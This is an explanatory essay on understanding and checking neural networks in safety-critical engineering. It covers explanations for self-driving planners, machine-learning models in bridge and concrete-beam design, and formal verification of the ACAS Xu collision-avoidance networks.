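*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes a network that turned a coarse video image of the road into a steering direction. Pomerleau trained it on two miles of divided highway while a person drove. It then steered by itself for about four miles, until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge.

The network had only four units between the image and the steering outputs, so Pomerleau could draw each unit's weights as a picture laid out like the camera image. The large weights were in the upper corners, and the centre and bottom of the image had little effect on the steering. During training, grass had always lined the left of the road. The further left the vehicle drifted, the bigger the patch of grass in the corner of the image, so the size of the patch was a good guide to how far to steer right. On the bridge,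 a barrier took the place of the grass. Pomerleau confirmed the problem on 180 test images, where the average steering error more than doubled for the 32 that contained a guardrail.

He needed this diagnosis because a common remedy made the network worse. Developers often add random noise to every pixel of the training images to keep a network from relying on accidental details. Here the noise hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network relied on the grass even more. A longer training drive might not have helped either, because bridges are so rare that a network can lower its total error by following the grass and steering badly on the few images without it.

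Instead, Pomerleau altered whole objects in the images. Three out of four times that the network was shown an image, his software added or changed a block of uniform brightness, usually near an upper corner, to imitate a passing car or a guardrail. The retrained network crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles, then a world record. The run ended when the road changed width, which exposed a fault that the analysis of the grass had not revealed.

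Even this tiny network could not be fully understood. Pomerleau concluded that one unit in another of his networks detected the left edge of the road, but some of its largest weights did not fit that explanation. Planners in today's self-driving cars are too large for anyone to understand by looking at pictures of their weights, and a safety driver needs to know what is wrong in time to act.

### Replacing the planner's last layer

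Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tried to give a driver this kind of information while the car is moving. They released the study as a preprint in 2024, and *Nature* published it in September 2026. Their method, the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), modifies the planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path. The planner came from Motional, a robotaxi company. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the study's senior authors, describes this planner in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps".

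The original planner compares several candidate paths. For each path τᵢ in a scene s, a deep network computes a list of activations zᵢ, and a final layer g turns the list into a score:

zᵢ = f(s, τᵢ),  rᵢ = g(zᵢ)

The planner picks the path with the highest score. Nobody has given the numbers in zᵢ names, so a driver could learn nothing from a display of them. CW-Net keeps f but replaces the final layer with two steps:

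cᵢ = h(zᵢ),  r′ᵢ = g′(cᵢ)

The classifier h scores each path on a set of concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The new scoring layer, g′, receives only these scores. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million examples of driving scenes with labelled concepts. They also designed CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions.

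Suppose there are three concepts and two candidate paths, and g′ is a weighted sum. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Path 1: keep going | Path 2: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Close to cyclist | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping up with traffic | +2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Total score** | | **−1.4** | **−0.2** |

The car stops because the total for stopping, −0.2, is higher than the total for going, −1.4. An engineer can check the reason by setting the scores for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero. The totals become 1.8 for going and 0.2 for stopping, so the car would have kept going. The car therefore stopped because of the stopped-vehicle score, and the same score would have stopped it even if the road was empty. The table also shows how the car could hit a cyclist. If there is a cyclist ahead but the classifier gives "close to cyclist" a score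 of zero, the totals don't take the cyclist into account.

As with the networks that Rudin's team built to identify birds, a person can follow only the last step of CW-Net's calculation.

### Three surprises on the road

The researchers put CW-Net in a Motional test car with a safety driver and studied three situations in which the car behaved unexpectedly. According to the preprint, these trials took place on a closed course or a private lot, and MIT News also reports a private track. Tomov writes that the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas.

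In one situation, the car stopped near parked cars. Of the three situations, this one is the weakest evidence for the method, because the concepts came from a variant of CW-Net that ran alongside the planner and did not affect the car's path. The explanation was therefore post hoc and may not have matched what actually made the planner stop the car.

In another case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver believed that the cone was the cause. The researchers took the cone away, and the car still stopped. This refuted the driver's theory without any explanation from CW-Net, but it didn't suggest another cause. CW-Net's display did, showing "approaching stopped vehicle" although there was no vehicle ahead. The driver could now expect the car to stop there with or without a cone, and Tomov reports that the explanation helped the researchers resolve the fault.

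In the third situation, the car consistently stopped in time for a cyclist, and the driver assumed it did so because it had detected the cyclist. CW-Net's explanations indicated that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had not been properly configured to detect cyclists and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. A separate emergency braking system had stopped the car when it got too close.

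This car would have passed a test that only counted collisions, since it stopped every time. But it stopped only because of the backup system, which might not stop it in time at a higher speed or on a wet road. A warning light that came on whenever the emergency system braked would have shown the driver much the same thing as CW-Net, without anybody interpreting a neural network. With a concept display, though, a driver may notice that the cyclist is missing from it before the emergency system has to act.

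### Are the concepts what their names suggest?

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful", and Eoin Kenny told MIT News that this provides "certain guarantees". Both claims are true in a narrow sense when CW-Net is choosing the path. The scoring layer receives only the concept scores, so those scores determine which path it ranks highest. But each explanation also names a concept, and the design doesn't guarantee that the name accurately describes what the score measures.

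The names were often wrong. In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues report a concept accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. Precision is the share of the classifier's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real occurrences that it reports. If these figures applied to the single concept of a stopped vehicle, and 100 of 610 scenes contained one, the classifier would report a stopped vehicle in about 335 scenes. It would be right in 77 of them and wrong in 258, and would miss 23 real ones. A classifier that never reported anything would have a higher accuracy, at 84%, but would be useless to a driver.

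The preprint lists a precision of 0.00 for bicycles, meaning that virtually none of the classifier's reports of a bicycle were correct. Because the classifier was so poor, its failure to report the cyclist correctly was weak evidence about how the original planner worked. The later analysis of the planned path established the danger.

Yet CW-Net drove well, performing within 1% of the planners that the researchers compared it with, and its new scoring layer agreed with the old planner's choices about 94% to 95% of the time. It is strange that such unreliable concepts can reproduce a complicated planner so closely. This may be partly because the scoring layer uses the exact scores, whereas precision depends on a cut-off for counting a concept as present. If the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is usually 0.9 when there is one and 0.6 when there isn't, a cut-off of 0.5 produces many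 false reports, but the scoring layer can still tell the cases apart. If so, the researchers could improve the display by raising the cut-off.

The scores may carry information that their names do not describe, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose that the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" also rises to 0.8 whenever there is a cyclist ahead. The car would correctly stop for the cyclist, but the display would report a stopped vehicle. The score would have caused the stop, but the driver would learn the wrong reason for it. One way to test for leakage is to replace the classifier's scores with correct yes-or-no labels. If the scoring layer then chooses much worse paths, it was probably relying on the extra information in the scores.

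The phantom vehicle near the cone has two possible explanations. Tomov attributes it to the planner, which he says was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data. But CW-Net's classifier may have introduced the error, since it produces many false reports and the new scoring layer acts on them. Running the original planner on a recording of the same approach would help to show which explanation is right. If it also chose to stop, CW-Net probably exposed a fault that was already there. The answer matters more to an engineer who has to repair the planner than to the driver, who can correctly predict in either case that this car will stop on an empty road.

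Motional's role is another reason for caution. Seven of the preprint's nine authors worked there, including Laura Major, now its chief executive. The method requires a car and access to the planner's activations, so outsiders could hardly have done the study. But a company that supplies the car and the planner also has a say in which failures the public hears about. The study also covers only three situations, and the researchers dropped a fourth, so it cannot show how often CW-Net's explanations mislead a driver in ordinary driving.

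### Better informed or safer?

The preprint also reports a study in which 120 people rated how strongly they agreed with a wrong belief about why the car behaved as it did. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. MIT News reports that in online studies for the published paper, which used real driving situations from Las Vegas, explanations made people significantly better at predicting what the car would do.

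This is good evidence that the explanations can correct a mistaken belief, but not that they make driving safer, because people in the online study were not controlling a car. The ratings also come from cases where the explanation pointed away from a mistake, so they do not measure how people would respond to the false reports that a precision of 23% implies. A driver who sees a warning about a stopped vehicle several times an hour on an empty road may start to ignore it. Ramachandram and colleagues warn about this kind of alarm fatigue.

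The driver's clearest change in behaviour on the road was extra caution near the cyclist. That was sensible, but the emergency system had already been stopping the car, so the explanation did not demonstrably prevent a collision. Reading a display also takes time. Pomerleau noted that a vehicle at 50 miles per hour travels nearly 75 feet per second, so a driver who looks at a dashboard for two seconds covers about 150 feet. Such explanations are probably most useful when nothing unexpected is happening, because the driver can then learn that the planner does not respond to cyclists and remember it the next time one appears.

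Researchers could test safety directly by randomly assigning safety drivers to drive with or without the display on a track with staged faults. They could measure how often each group took over when necessary, how quickly it did so, and how often it took over for no reason. They should include occasions when the display is wrong. Until somebody runs such a trial, the case for CW-Net as a safety device rests on the plausible assumption that a driver who predicts the car better will also intervene better. Its value to engineers is easier to defend, since they can check an explanation before acting on it. Engineers can also protect cyclists without understanding the planner, by testing the emergency braking system or formally verifying it, which means proving mathematically that it meets a stated requirement.

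### Reasons written in sentences

Many newer driving models combine a language model with a planner and generate a written reason, such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they produce a path. Written reasons can describe far more situations than a fixed list of concepts. But the planner doesn't have to use them, and studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that planners often rely on them very little.

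Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 samples from recordings of human driving. To produce the written reasoning used in training, they gave GPT-4.1 the path the human driver had taken and asked it to explain the logic behind that path. When they trained versions of the models without the written reasoning, planning scores hardly changed, but leaving out the car's speed, recent positions and route lowered them sharply. A version trained with neither camera images nor written reasoning planned at least as well as the full version.

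That result partly reflects how predictable most driving is. A car travelling straight ahead at 30 miles per hour will usually still be doing so a second later, so its recent movement predicts its next few positions well, but not when a child runs into the road. Like Pomerleau's network, which relied on the grass, a model that relies on recent movement can score well on recorded journeys but will fail when a safety driver most needs it to work.

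*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify which parts of a scene matter. In its example, a car is driving towards a green light, with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the shoulder. The light is the reason the car can proceed, the pedestrian would matter if they stepped into the road, and the parked car is irrelevant. Guessing would score about 46% on such questions, because most had two possible answers and the rest had four. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly were not reliably better at adjusting their paths when the scene was altered. With so few models, the test could have missed a modest relationship, but a safety driver should not take a correct answer as proof that the car has chosen a good path.

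The most direct evidence comes from editing a model's reasons and watching what happens to the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They replaced a reason such as "nudge left" with "nudge right" and had the model compute a new path for the same scene. Because any change of wording might disturb the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning, and subtracted its effect:

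Δ = D(a_edited, a_original) − D(a_paraphrased, a_original)

Here each a is a path, and D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. Changing the meaning of the model's reasons had the largest effect in Alpamayo-1.5, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia. Its path moved 0.64 metres more than it did with a paraphrase, about 19% of the 3.28 metres it moved with the cameras blanked out. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to having their reasons deleted or replaced by meaningless filler than to most changes of meaning. They seem to need some text in that position, but its content matters less.

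Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the camera images. Encouragingly, the models' explanations no longer included the missing objects, but their paths did not always match the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the altered images, its explanation was that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path barely changed.

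Finally, they checked whether the models' unedited reasons at least described the paths correctly. When AutoVLA's reasons mentioned going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The same was true of Alpamayo-1.5 in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The test uses only the path's endpoint, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a mismatch. But the typical endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were one centimetre apart, so the stated direction was almost useless for predicting the path.

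AutoVLA's reasons are therefore more useful to a safety driver than Alpamayo-1.5's, even though editing them has less effect on the path. A driver can use an accurate description to anticipate where the car will go, whether or not the description causes the movement. An engineer who wants to know why the car went there needs a description that does cause the movement, because otherwise the description and the path may both come from something the text never mentions. The driver should also be careful, because AutoVLA was tested on recorded scenes from two datasets, and its reasons may stop matching its paths in unusual situations, such as the first bridge after miles of grass.

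## Neural networks in bridge design and inspection

Engineers have weeks or months to check a bridge design, while a safety driver in a self-driving car has seconds to react. Engineers can also check the design without using the neural network that helped produce it. But they have much less data than the developers of self-driving cars, and a study of how concrete beams break may have only a few hundred laboratory tests. Nobody appears to have traced a bridge collapse to a neural network, so the evidence about the risks comes from tests and simulations.

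### Faster calculations, new layouts and photographs of cracks

Engineers analyse complicated structures with the finite-element method, in which software divides a structure into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics for them together. Girotto, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Size Effect of Slender and Thick Reinforced Concrete Members Without Transverse Reinforcement*, needed about 30 minutes of computing to simulate each concrete beam. At that rate, 1,000 versions of a design would take about three weeks. Researchers therefore train a surrogate, a fast model that imitates the slow calculation, on a limited number of its results. Achhab, Jehel and Gatuingt (2025), in *A surrogate-based approach to accelerate the design and build phases*, use one to sort possible designs for a four-span concrete railway bridge into safe and unsafe.

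*Bayesian Surrogates for Risk-Aware Pre-Assessment of Aging Bridge Portfolios* (2025) describes a neural network for older bridges, based on the range of bridges that the Swiss Federal Railways own. It estimates the ratio of a bridge's resistance to the demand on it, which must be at least 1 to meet the code. The network also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, so a railway could prioritize bridges with low or uncertain estimates for full analysis.

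An engineer who uses a surrogate only to search for a good design has little need to understand how it works, because she can run the full calculation on the design she picks. Mistakes matter more when engineers use a surrogate to screen old bridges, because a bridge with a reassuring result may get no further analysis.

Other software looks for shapes and sizes that use less material. *BridgeNet* (2025), which presents a dataset of bridge models, lists machine-learning projects that choose cross-sections for building frames or find efficient shapes. *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* (Naser, 2025) describes a search for a design for a concrete-filled steel column. The winning design met every constraint but needed a tube 380 mm across, which is not a standard size. An engineer can catch such a mistake by looking at the design.

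Researchers also train networks to find cracks in photographs. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025), a review of ways to transfer damage detection from one structure to another, cites work on inspecting images of concrete bridges after disasters. When a network flags a crack, an inspector can check the photograph, but missed cracks are harder to catch. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show a crack, and that a network flags 300 photographs, including 95 of the cracked ones. The other five are among the 9,700 unflagged photographs, which nobody looks at. An inspector who checked 500 of those at random would probably find none of the five. If a saliency map showed during development that the network responds to dark lines, the developers could test it on cracks filled with pale mineral deposits.

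Most work on neural networks in bridge design and inspection is still research. Naser (2025), in *The Engineer's Dilemma*, reports that the industry has not fully adopted machine learning and that building codes lack explicit provisions for it. Firms that want legal certainty may therefore limit it to research or less critical tasks. Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, in *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, gives possible uses of AI, such as finding design standards, helping to create finite-element models and assessing existing structures.

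### Why engineers want reasons

In many European countries, a named engineer signs off a design and is personally responsible for it. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) tells engineers to approve only work that they understand well enough to justify from established principles, evidence and standards. A second engineer may also have to check the design. If the only basis for a beam's stated strength is a network's output of 400 kilonewtons, the second engineer has no steps or assumptions to examine.

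Bridges also differ in design, materials and site. A lender can count how many of thousands of similar applicants default, but a bridge may be the only one of its kind. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks* (2025) describes one response, in which researchers trained a network on 1,024 simulations of one bridge, then adapted it to another with only 256 more. The network predicts how the bridge moves, and other software uses those predictions to infer damage from sensor readings. This saves a lot of computing, but any mistake in the 256 simulations will carry over to the network.

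Naser points out that engineers who distrust machine learning routinely use formulas that also come from fitting curves to test results, with little basis in physical law. Engineers accept these formulas partly because they can trace how each variable affects the answer, and partly because the formulas have worked for decades. A formula's long use is weaker evidence that it will work for a new structure if nobody has used it on a similar one.

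### Predicting when a concrete beam will break

A beam fails in shear when a diagonal crack opens and the two sides slide past each other, often with little warning. Engineers can strengthen the beam with steel loops called stirrups. They have no generally accepted theory of shear strength for beams without stirrups, so researchers have tried machine learning.

David, Olalusi and colleagues (2024), in *Suitability of Mechanics-Based and Optimized Machine Learning-Based Models*, used 784 laboratory tests of such beams to compare seven machine-learning models with three formulas based on mechanics. One model was a neural network, but the two most accurate were boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. The best model explained 97.4% of the variation in strength, which is less impressive than it sounds because much of that variation arises from big beams carrying more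 than small ones.

The ratio of measured to predicted strength had a scatter of 14% for the boosted trees and 16% for the best mechanics formula. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one beam in 20 would break below 77% of the load the trees predict, compared with 75% for the formula. The trees are more accurate, but designers would still need a safety margin.

David and colleagues then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, and found that width and depth mattered most. This agrees with mechanics in an obvious way, since a wider or deeper beam contains more concrete, but the result does not show whether the model has learned the most dangerous effect of depth.

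To compare beams of different sizes, engineers divide the force V that breaks a beam by its width b and its depth d, which gives the shear stress v = V/(bd). Deeper beams carry more force in total, but they break at a lower stress. Girotto and colleagues describe this size effect with a formula from fracture mechanics:

v(d) = v₀ / √(1 + d/d₀)

Here v₀ is the stress at which a very small beam would break, and d₀ determines how quickly the stress falls with depth. In a model that predicts V, depth will probably rank among the most important inputs whether or not the model has learned the size effect. A model that predicts v is easier to check, because greater depth should lower its output. *Simulating size effect on shear strength of RC beams without stirrups* (2004) used a network of this kind with only five hidden neurons. Oreta (2005) reports in *Neural network modeling of shear strength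 of reinforced concrete beams* that such a network reproduced the size effect.

*Failure mode and effects analysis of RC members* (Mangalathu, Hwang and Jeon, 2020) and *An Explainable Prediction Framework for Engineering Problems* (Tahmassebi, Motamedi and colleagues, 2021) also use Shapley values, to study how concrete columns and walls fail. Tahmassebi and colleagues took tests of 311 columns, held back 94 and trained boosted trees on the rest. They found that the column's proportions and its steel mattered most, which is consistent with mechanics, since stocky columns are more likely to fail in shear. The model identified the type of failure in 86 of the 94 held-back columns, or 91%, while always answering "bending" would have scored 70%. But it was right about only 9 of the 15 columns that failed through a mixture of bending and shear. It classified three of them as bending failures,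 which could leave an engineer unprepared for a sudden break. A simple count of right and wrong answers reveals this weakness, which can't be seen from the leading inputs.

Accurate models can also yield conflicting explanations. *Shear strength prediction of RC beams using mechanics-informed machine learning* (2026) reports that nine kinds of model accurately predicted the strength of 193 beams, but that their Shapley values gave inconsistent rankings of the inputs. The rankings became consistent when the researchers replaced the raw inputs with quantities from mechanics. Naser found that, for one column in a fire, Shapley values and another popular method gave conflicting results on whether some inputs raised or lowered the same model's prediction. Engineers therefore have reason to be wary of treating one set of attributions as a finding about how concrete behaves.

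### A beam deeper than any in the data

Large beams are heavy and expensive to test, so most of the beams in the databases behind design codes are less than a metre deep. An invented example illustrates the danger of going further. A network learns from beams up to one metre deep and predicts the stress at failure, in megapascals (MPa), from the depth in metres:

v = 0.78 − 0.13d + 0.20 max(0, d − 0.9)

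The last term comes from a neuron that is active only for beams deeper than 0.9 metres. The network learned this term because a few of the deepest test beams happened to be strong. The table compares the network's predictions with the true strength, which follows the size-effect formula with v₀ = 0.80 MPa and d₀ = 2 metres. The attribution is relative to a beam 0.4 metres deep. Since the beams differ only in depth, depth accounts for the whole difference.

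| Depth | Predicted stress at failure | True stress at failure | Attribution to depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.9 m | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.07 |
| 1.0 m | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| 2.0 m | 0.74 | 0.57 | +0.01 |
| 3.0 m | 0.81 | 0.51 | +0.08 |

The network is off by at most about 3% on beams like those in its data, so it passes any test on them, but it overestimates the strength of a beam three metres deep by 60%. The predicted strength of 0.81 MPa isn't obviously wrong. The positive attribution for depth is, to anyone who knows that deeper beams break at a lower stress. The engineer has to calculate the attribution for the beam she plans to build, because the sign is correct for beams within the data.

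She could also find the fault by plotting the predictions against depth, or by noticing that three metres is outside the range of the data. Software can check the range automatically, which is worth doing because researchers have begun to offer such models to practising engineers. *An interpretable machine learning approach* (2026), for example, comes with a web tool for predicting shear strength.

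Readable formulas can fail in the same way. The American concrete code of 2014 had a simple formula for shear strength:

V = 0.17 √f × b × d,

where f is the strength of the concrete in MPa and b and d are in millimetres. Dividing both sides by bd leaves no d on the right, so anybody could see that the formula ignored the size effect. When Girotto and colleagues simulated beams from one to four metres deep, the beams' strength averaged only 60% of the formula's prediction, and 52% for the deepest. These figures leave out the safety factors that designers apply. The researchers also had only six laboratory tests with which to validate their simulations, although one of those beams was four metres deep. The 2019 code added a factor for depth, and its predictions were cautious on average.

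### Explanations that agree with the textbook

An attribution can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. The European code of 2005 included a factor that lowered the predicted stress for deeper beams, so an engineer who checked only the direction of the effect would have approved the formula. But the factor was too weak, and the simulated beams had on average only 73% of the predicted strength.

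Naser provides another example, though without drawing this conclusion. Naser used a model trained on about 140 fire tests of concrete columns to look for a design that would last at least 120 minutes. The model predicted about 144 minutes for the best design, and Naser found that the Shapley values agreed with the principles of fire resistance. For instance, a thicker layer of concrete over the steel increased the predicted time, and greater height reduced it. But the model's predictions for columns held back for testing were wrong by 32 minutes on average, which is more than the design's 24-minute margin. The column could therefore easily fall short, even though every reason given for its strength was sensible.

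Attributions also cover only the model's inputs. If nobody recorded a beam's corrosion, or if the designer underestimated the traffic, the explanation of the beam's strength will not show the error.

### Independent checks, load tests and safety factors

The usual protection against a mistaken calculation is a second calculation that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Two networks trained on the same 784 beams are a poor check on each other, because the same deep beams are missing from their training data. A calculation from mechanics is a better check, and an engineer can do it without knowing how either network works.

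The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* applies the principle of independent checking to language models. Britain's standard for major roads and bridges has four categories of check, and the two strictest require independent tools as well as independent people. The institution therefore advises designers to record which language model they used, and checkers to avoid any tool based on the same model. It can be hard to tell which model a product uses from its name, since many companies' tools run on the same few commercial models. The institution also strongly discourages using a language model in place of a human checker. The guidance, from 2025, quotes GPT-4 on its arithmetic mistakes, and newer models calculate much better. The advice about independence remains sound, because two copies of a better model can still misread a drawing in the same way.

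Load tests can extend the data to larger structures. Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020), in *Shear Behavior of Thick Slabs*, report experiments on slab strips, designed to narrow the gap in size between earlier test specimens and the large members in use today. Engineers can also load a finished bridge with heavy lorries. Such a test shows that the bridge can carry that load on that day, but not how much more it could carry or how it will age.

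Safety factors allow for ordinary errors, such as the 14% scatter in the beam study, but they are less reliable for beams outside the range of the data. In the invented example, dividing the predicted 0.81 MPa by a safety factor of 1.5 gives 0.54 MPa, which is still more than the three-metre beam can withstand.

### Building physical laws into a model

Developers can reduce the danger by training a network to follow known equations as well as data. Training then minimises

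(1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ (1/m) Σ rⱼ².

The first part is the average squared error on n known results, where ŷ is the prediction and y the correct value. In the second part, r measures how far the network's output is from satisfying an equation of mechanics at each of m chosen points, and λ sets how much the equation counts. This penalty discourages violations of the equation but does not rule them out. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Graph Neural Networks and Physics Informed Learning* (2025) uses this approach for an I-beam, with an equation that relates the forces on an elastic solid to its change of shape.

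Li, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression for the Constitutive Modeling of Concrete*, tested what physical knowledge adds outside the data. Their model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, not a neural network. It predicts the strength of concrete under pressure from the sides, and replaces one part of a standard engineering model while keeping the rest. Without constraints, it was accurate near the conditions of the experiments but broke physical rules beyond them, even when the researchers added simulated data. They then restricted how its predictions could change. One thing engineers know, for example, is that concrete gets stronger as the pressure p around it rises, which they can write as

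∂Γ/∂p ≥ 0,

where Γ is the strength. With constraints of this kind, the model was markedly more accurate, including at pressures above those in its training data.

A stricter method builds the rule into the network's structure. In *Learning constitutive laws under explicit strain limits* (2026), a network predicts how far a material deforms under stress. Its design guarantees that the deformation never decreases as stress rises and never exceeds a set limit, even for stresses far outside the data.

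Such rules exclude impossible predictions but not all wrong ones. If a rule prevented the invented beam network from predicting a higher stress at failure for a deeper beam, the network might still predict 0.66 MPa for every beam deeper than 0.9 metres, which would be about 30% too high at three metres. Somebody also has to know the rule in advance, which is easier for concrete than for loan applicants.

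### Who is responsible for the output?

Engineering bodies agree that using AI does not reduce an engineer's responsibility. The American Society of Civil Engineers states in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI cannot be held accountable or replace a licensed engineer's judgement. Engineers Europe, which also holds engineers responsible, recommends stricter checks for riskier uses. It says a competent engineer should review a technical summary drafted by AI, while output that affects safety-critical parts needs formal verification, a clear link to its data and assumptions, and an independent review.

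The bodies differ more on what engineers have to understand. Engineers Europe wants them to understand the work they approve and have a working knowledge of the tool's strengths and limits. An engineer could meet that standard by justifying a beam with her own calculation, even if she could not explain the network that suggested it. America's National Society of Professional Engineers goes further and wants AI systems to be explainable, so that users can understand how they reach decisions. It also wants people who develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

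Engineers Europe's standard is more practical for design, since engineers already rely on finite-element software whose code they have never read. But they know which equations the software solves and can test it on problems with known answers. A network trained on test results isn't based on such equations, so an engineer needs to know at least which structures it learned from. Girotto and colleagues note that most design codes don't provide this information about their own formulas either.

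In *The Engineer's Dilemma*, Naser suggests a legal route for methods that building codes do not list. Some codes allow such a method if the engineer demonstrates that the result is at least as safe. The engineer could support a neural network's prediction with experiments, simulations and a record of its assumptions. However, it is unclear how to prove that a network is as safe as an established formula, and courts have decided few cases about machine learning in engineering.

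All of these rules depend on engineers who can recognise a bad answer. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns that firms may deskill their younger engineers if AI takes over work that graduates used to do. It suggests withholding such tools from the most junior staff until they have shown that they understand the process.

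## Aircraft collision avoidance and proof without explanation

A drone that has to turn away from another aircraft needs an answer within seconds, so its developers must check the system that produces the answer beforehand. One way is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a given range. For neural networks, the best-known test case is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

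### A two-gigabyte table in 45 small networks

When another aircraft comes near, ACAS Xu advises whether and how to turn. Its developers scored each possible piece of advice in a great many situations and stored the scores in a table. According to *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft electronics.

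Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. They divided the work among 45 small networks because this made computing an answer about as fast as looking it up in the table. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes. In simulations they performed as well as the table, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018).

Seven facts describe each situation. Two of them, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advice, determine which network to use. That network receives the other five:

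- the distance to the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed

Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

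A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives advice for every situation between them. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could pass such a test and still give dangerous advice in a situation the test did not include. A network may also be unnecessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking the tables with a branching structure of yes-or-no questions instead.

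### Searching for an input that breaks a rule

To prove a property, Katz and colleagues search for a counterexample. They first write the property as limits on the inputs and outputs, for example that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. The software then looks for an input within those limits for which some other advice scores at least as well. If it rules out every such input, the property holds.

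The difficulty comes from the neurons. Each one is "on" if its total is positive and otherwise "off", with an output of zero. Once the software assumes which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which a standard method called the simplex algorithm can solve.

An invented network with two neurons shows how this works. Its input x is the direction of a nearby intruder, from 10 degrees left (−10) to 10 degrees right (+10).

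h₁ = max(0, x − 2.3), h₂ = max(0, 2.7 − x)

turn score = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

The network advises a turn if the score is above zero. The aim is to prove that it does so for every direction in the range. A tester who tried every whole degree would find no fault, because the score is 0.2 at 2 and 3 degrees and higher at every other whole degree. The software instead goes through the four combinations of on and off.

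| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible directions | Turn score | Can it be zero or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | −10 to 2.3 | 2.2 − x | Yes, from 2.2 to 2.3 |
| On | On | 2.3 to 2.7 | −0.1 | Yes, throughout |
| On | Off | 2.7 to 10 | x − 2.8 | Yes, from 2.7 to 2.8 |
| Off | Off | None | | No |

The network therefore fails to advise a turn when the intruder is between 2.2 and 2.8 degrees to the right. If retraining changes the 0.5 in the formula to 0.3, the lowest possible score becomes 0.1. The answer in all four rows is then no, so the property holds for every direction, including those nobody tested. The proof does not require knowing what either neuron represents.

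With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to try. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' method, avoids most of them by letting a neuron's output temporarily be wrong for its input. In the example, it could start at x = 0 and require a turn score of zero, so h₁ and h₂ must add up to 0.5. It sets h₂ to 0.5, although the second neuron's output at x = 0 should be 2.7. To repair the mismatch, it moves x to 2.2, where h₂ is 0.5 and h₁ is zero, and so finds a counterexample without trying any combinations.

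Reluplex considers the on and off cases separately only for neurons it has had to repair several times. It also calculates the range of totals that each neuron can receive. If the example covered only directions up to 2 degrees, the first neuron would always be off and the second always on, leaving a single case to solve. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons into cases was often enough for these ranges to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

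### Which properties held

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four of them on most or all of the 45 networks and six on one network each.

| Property | Held | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in similar conditions | 1 | 35 | 0 |
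| The network never advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four properties) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The network never advises a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

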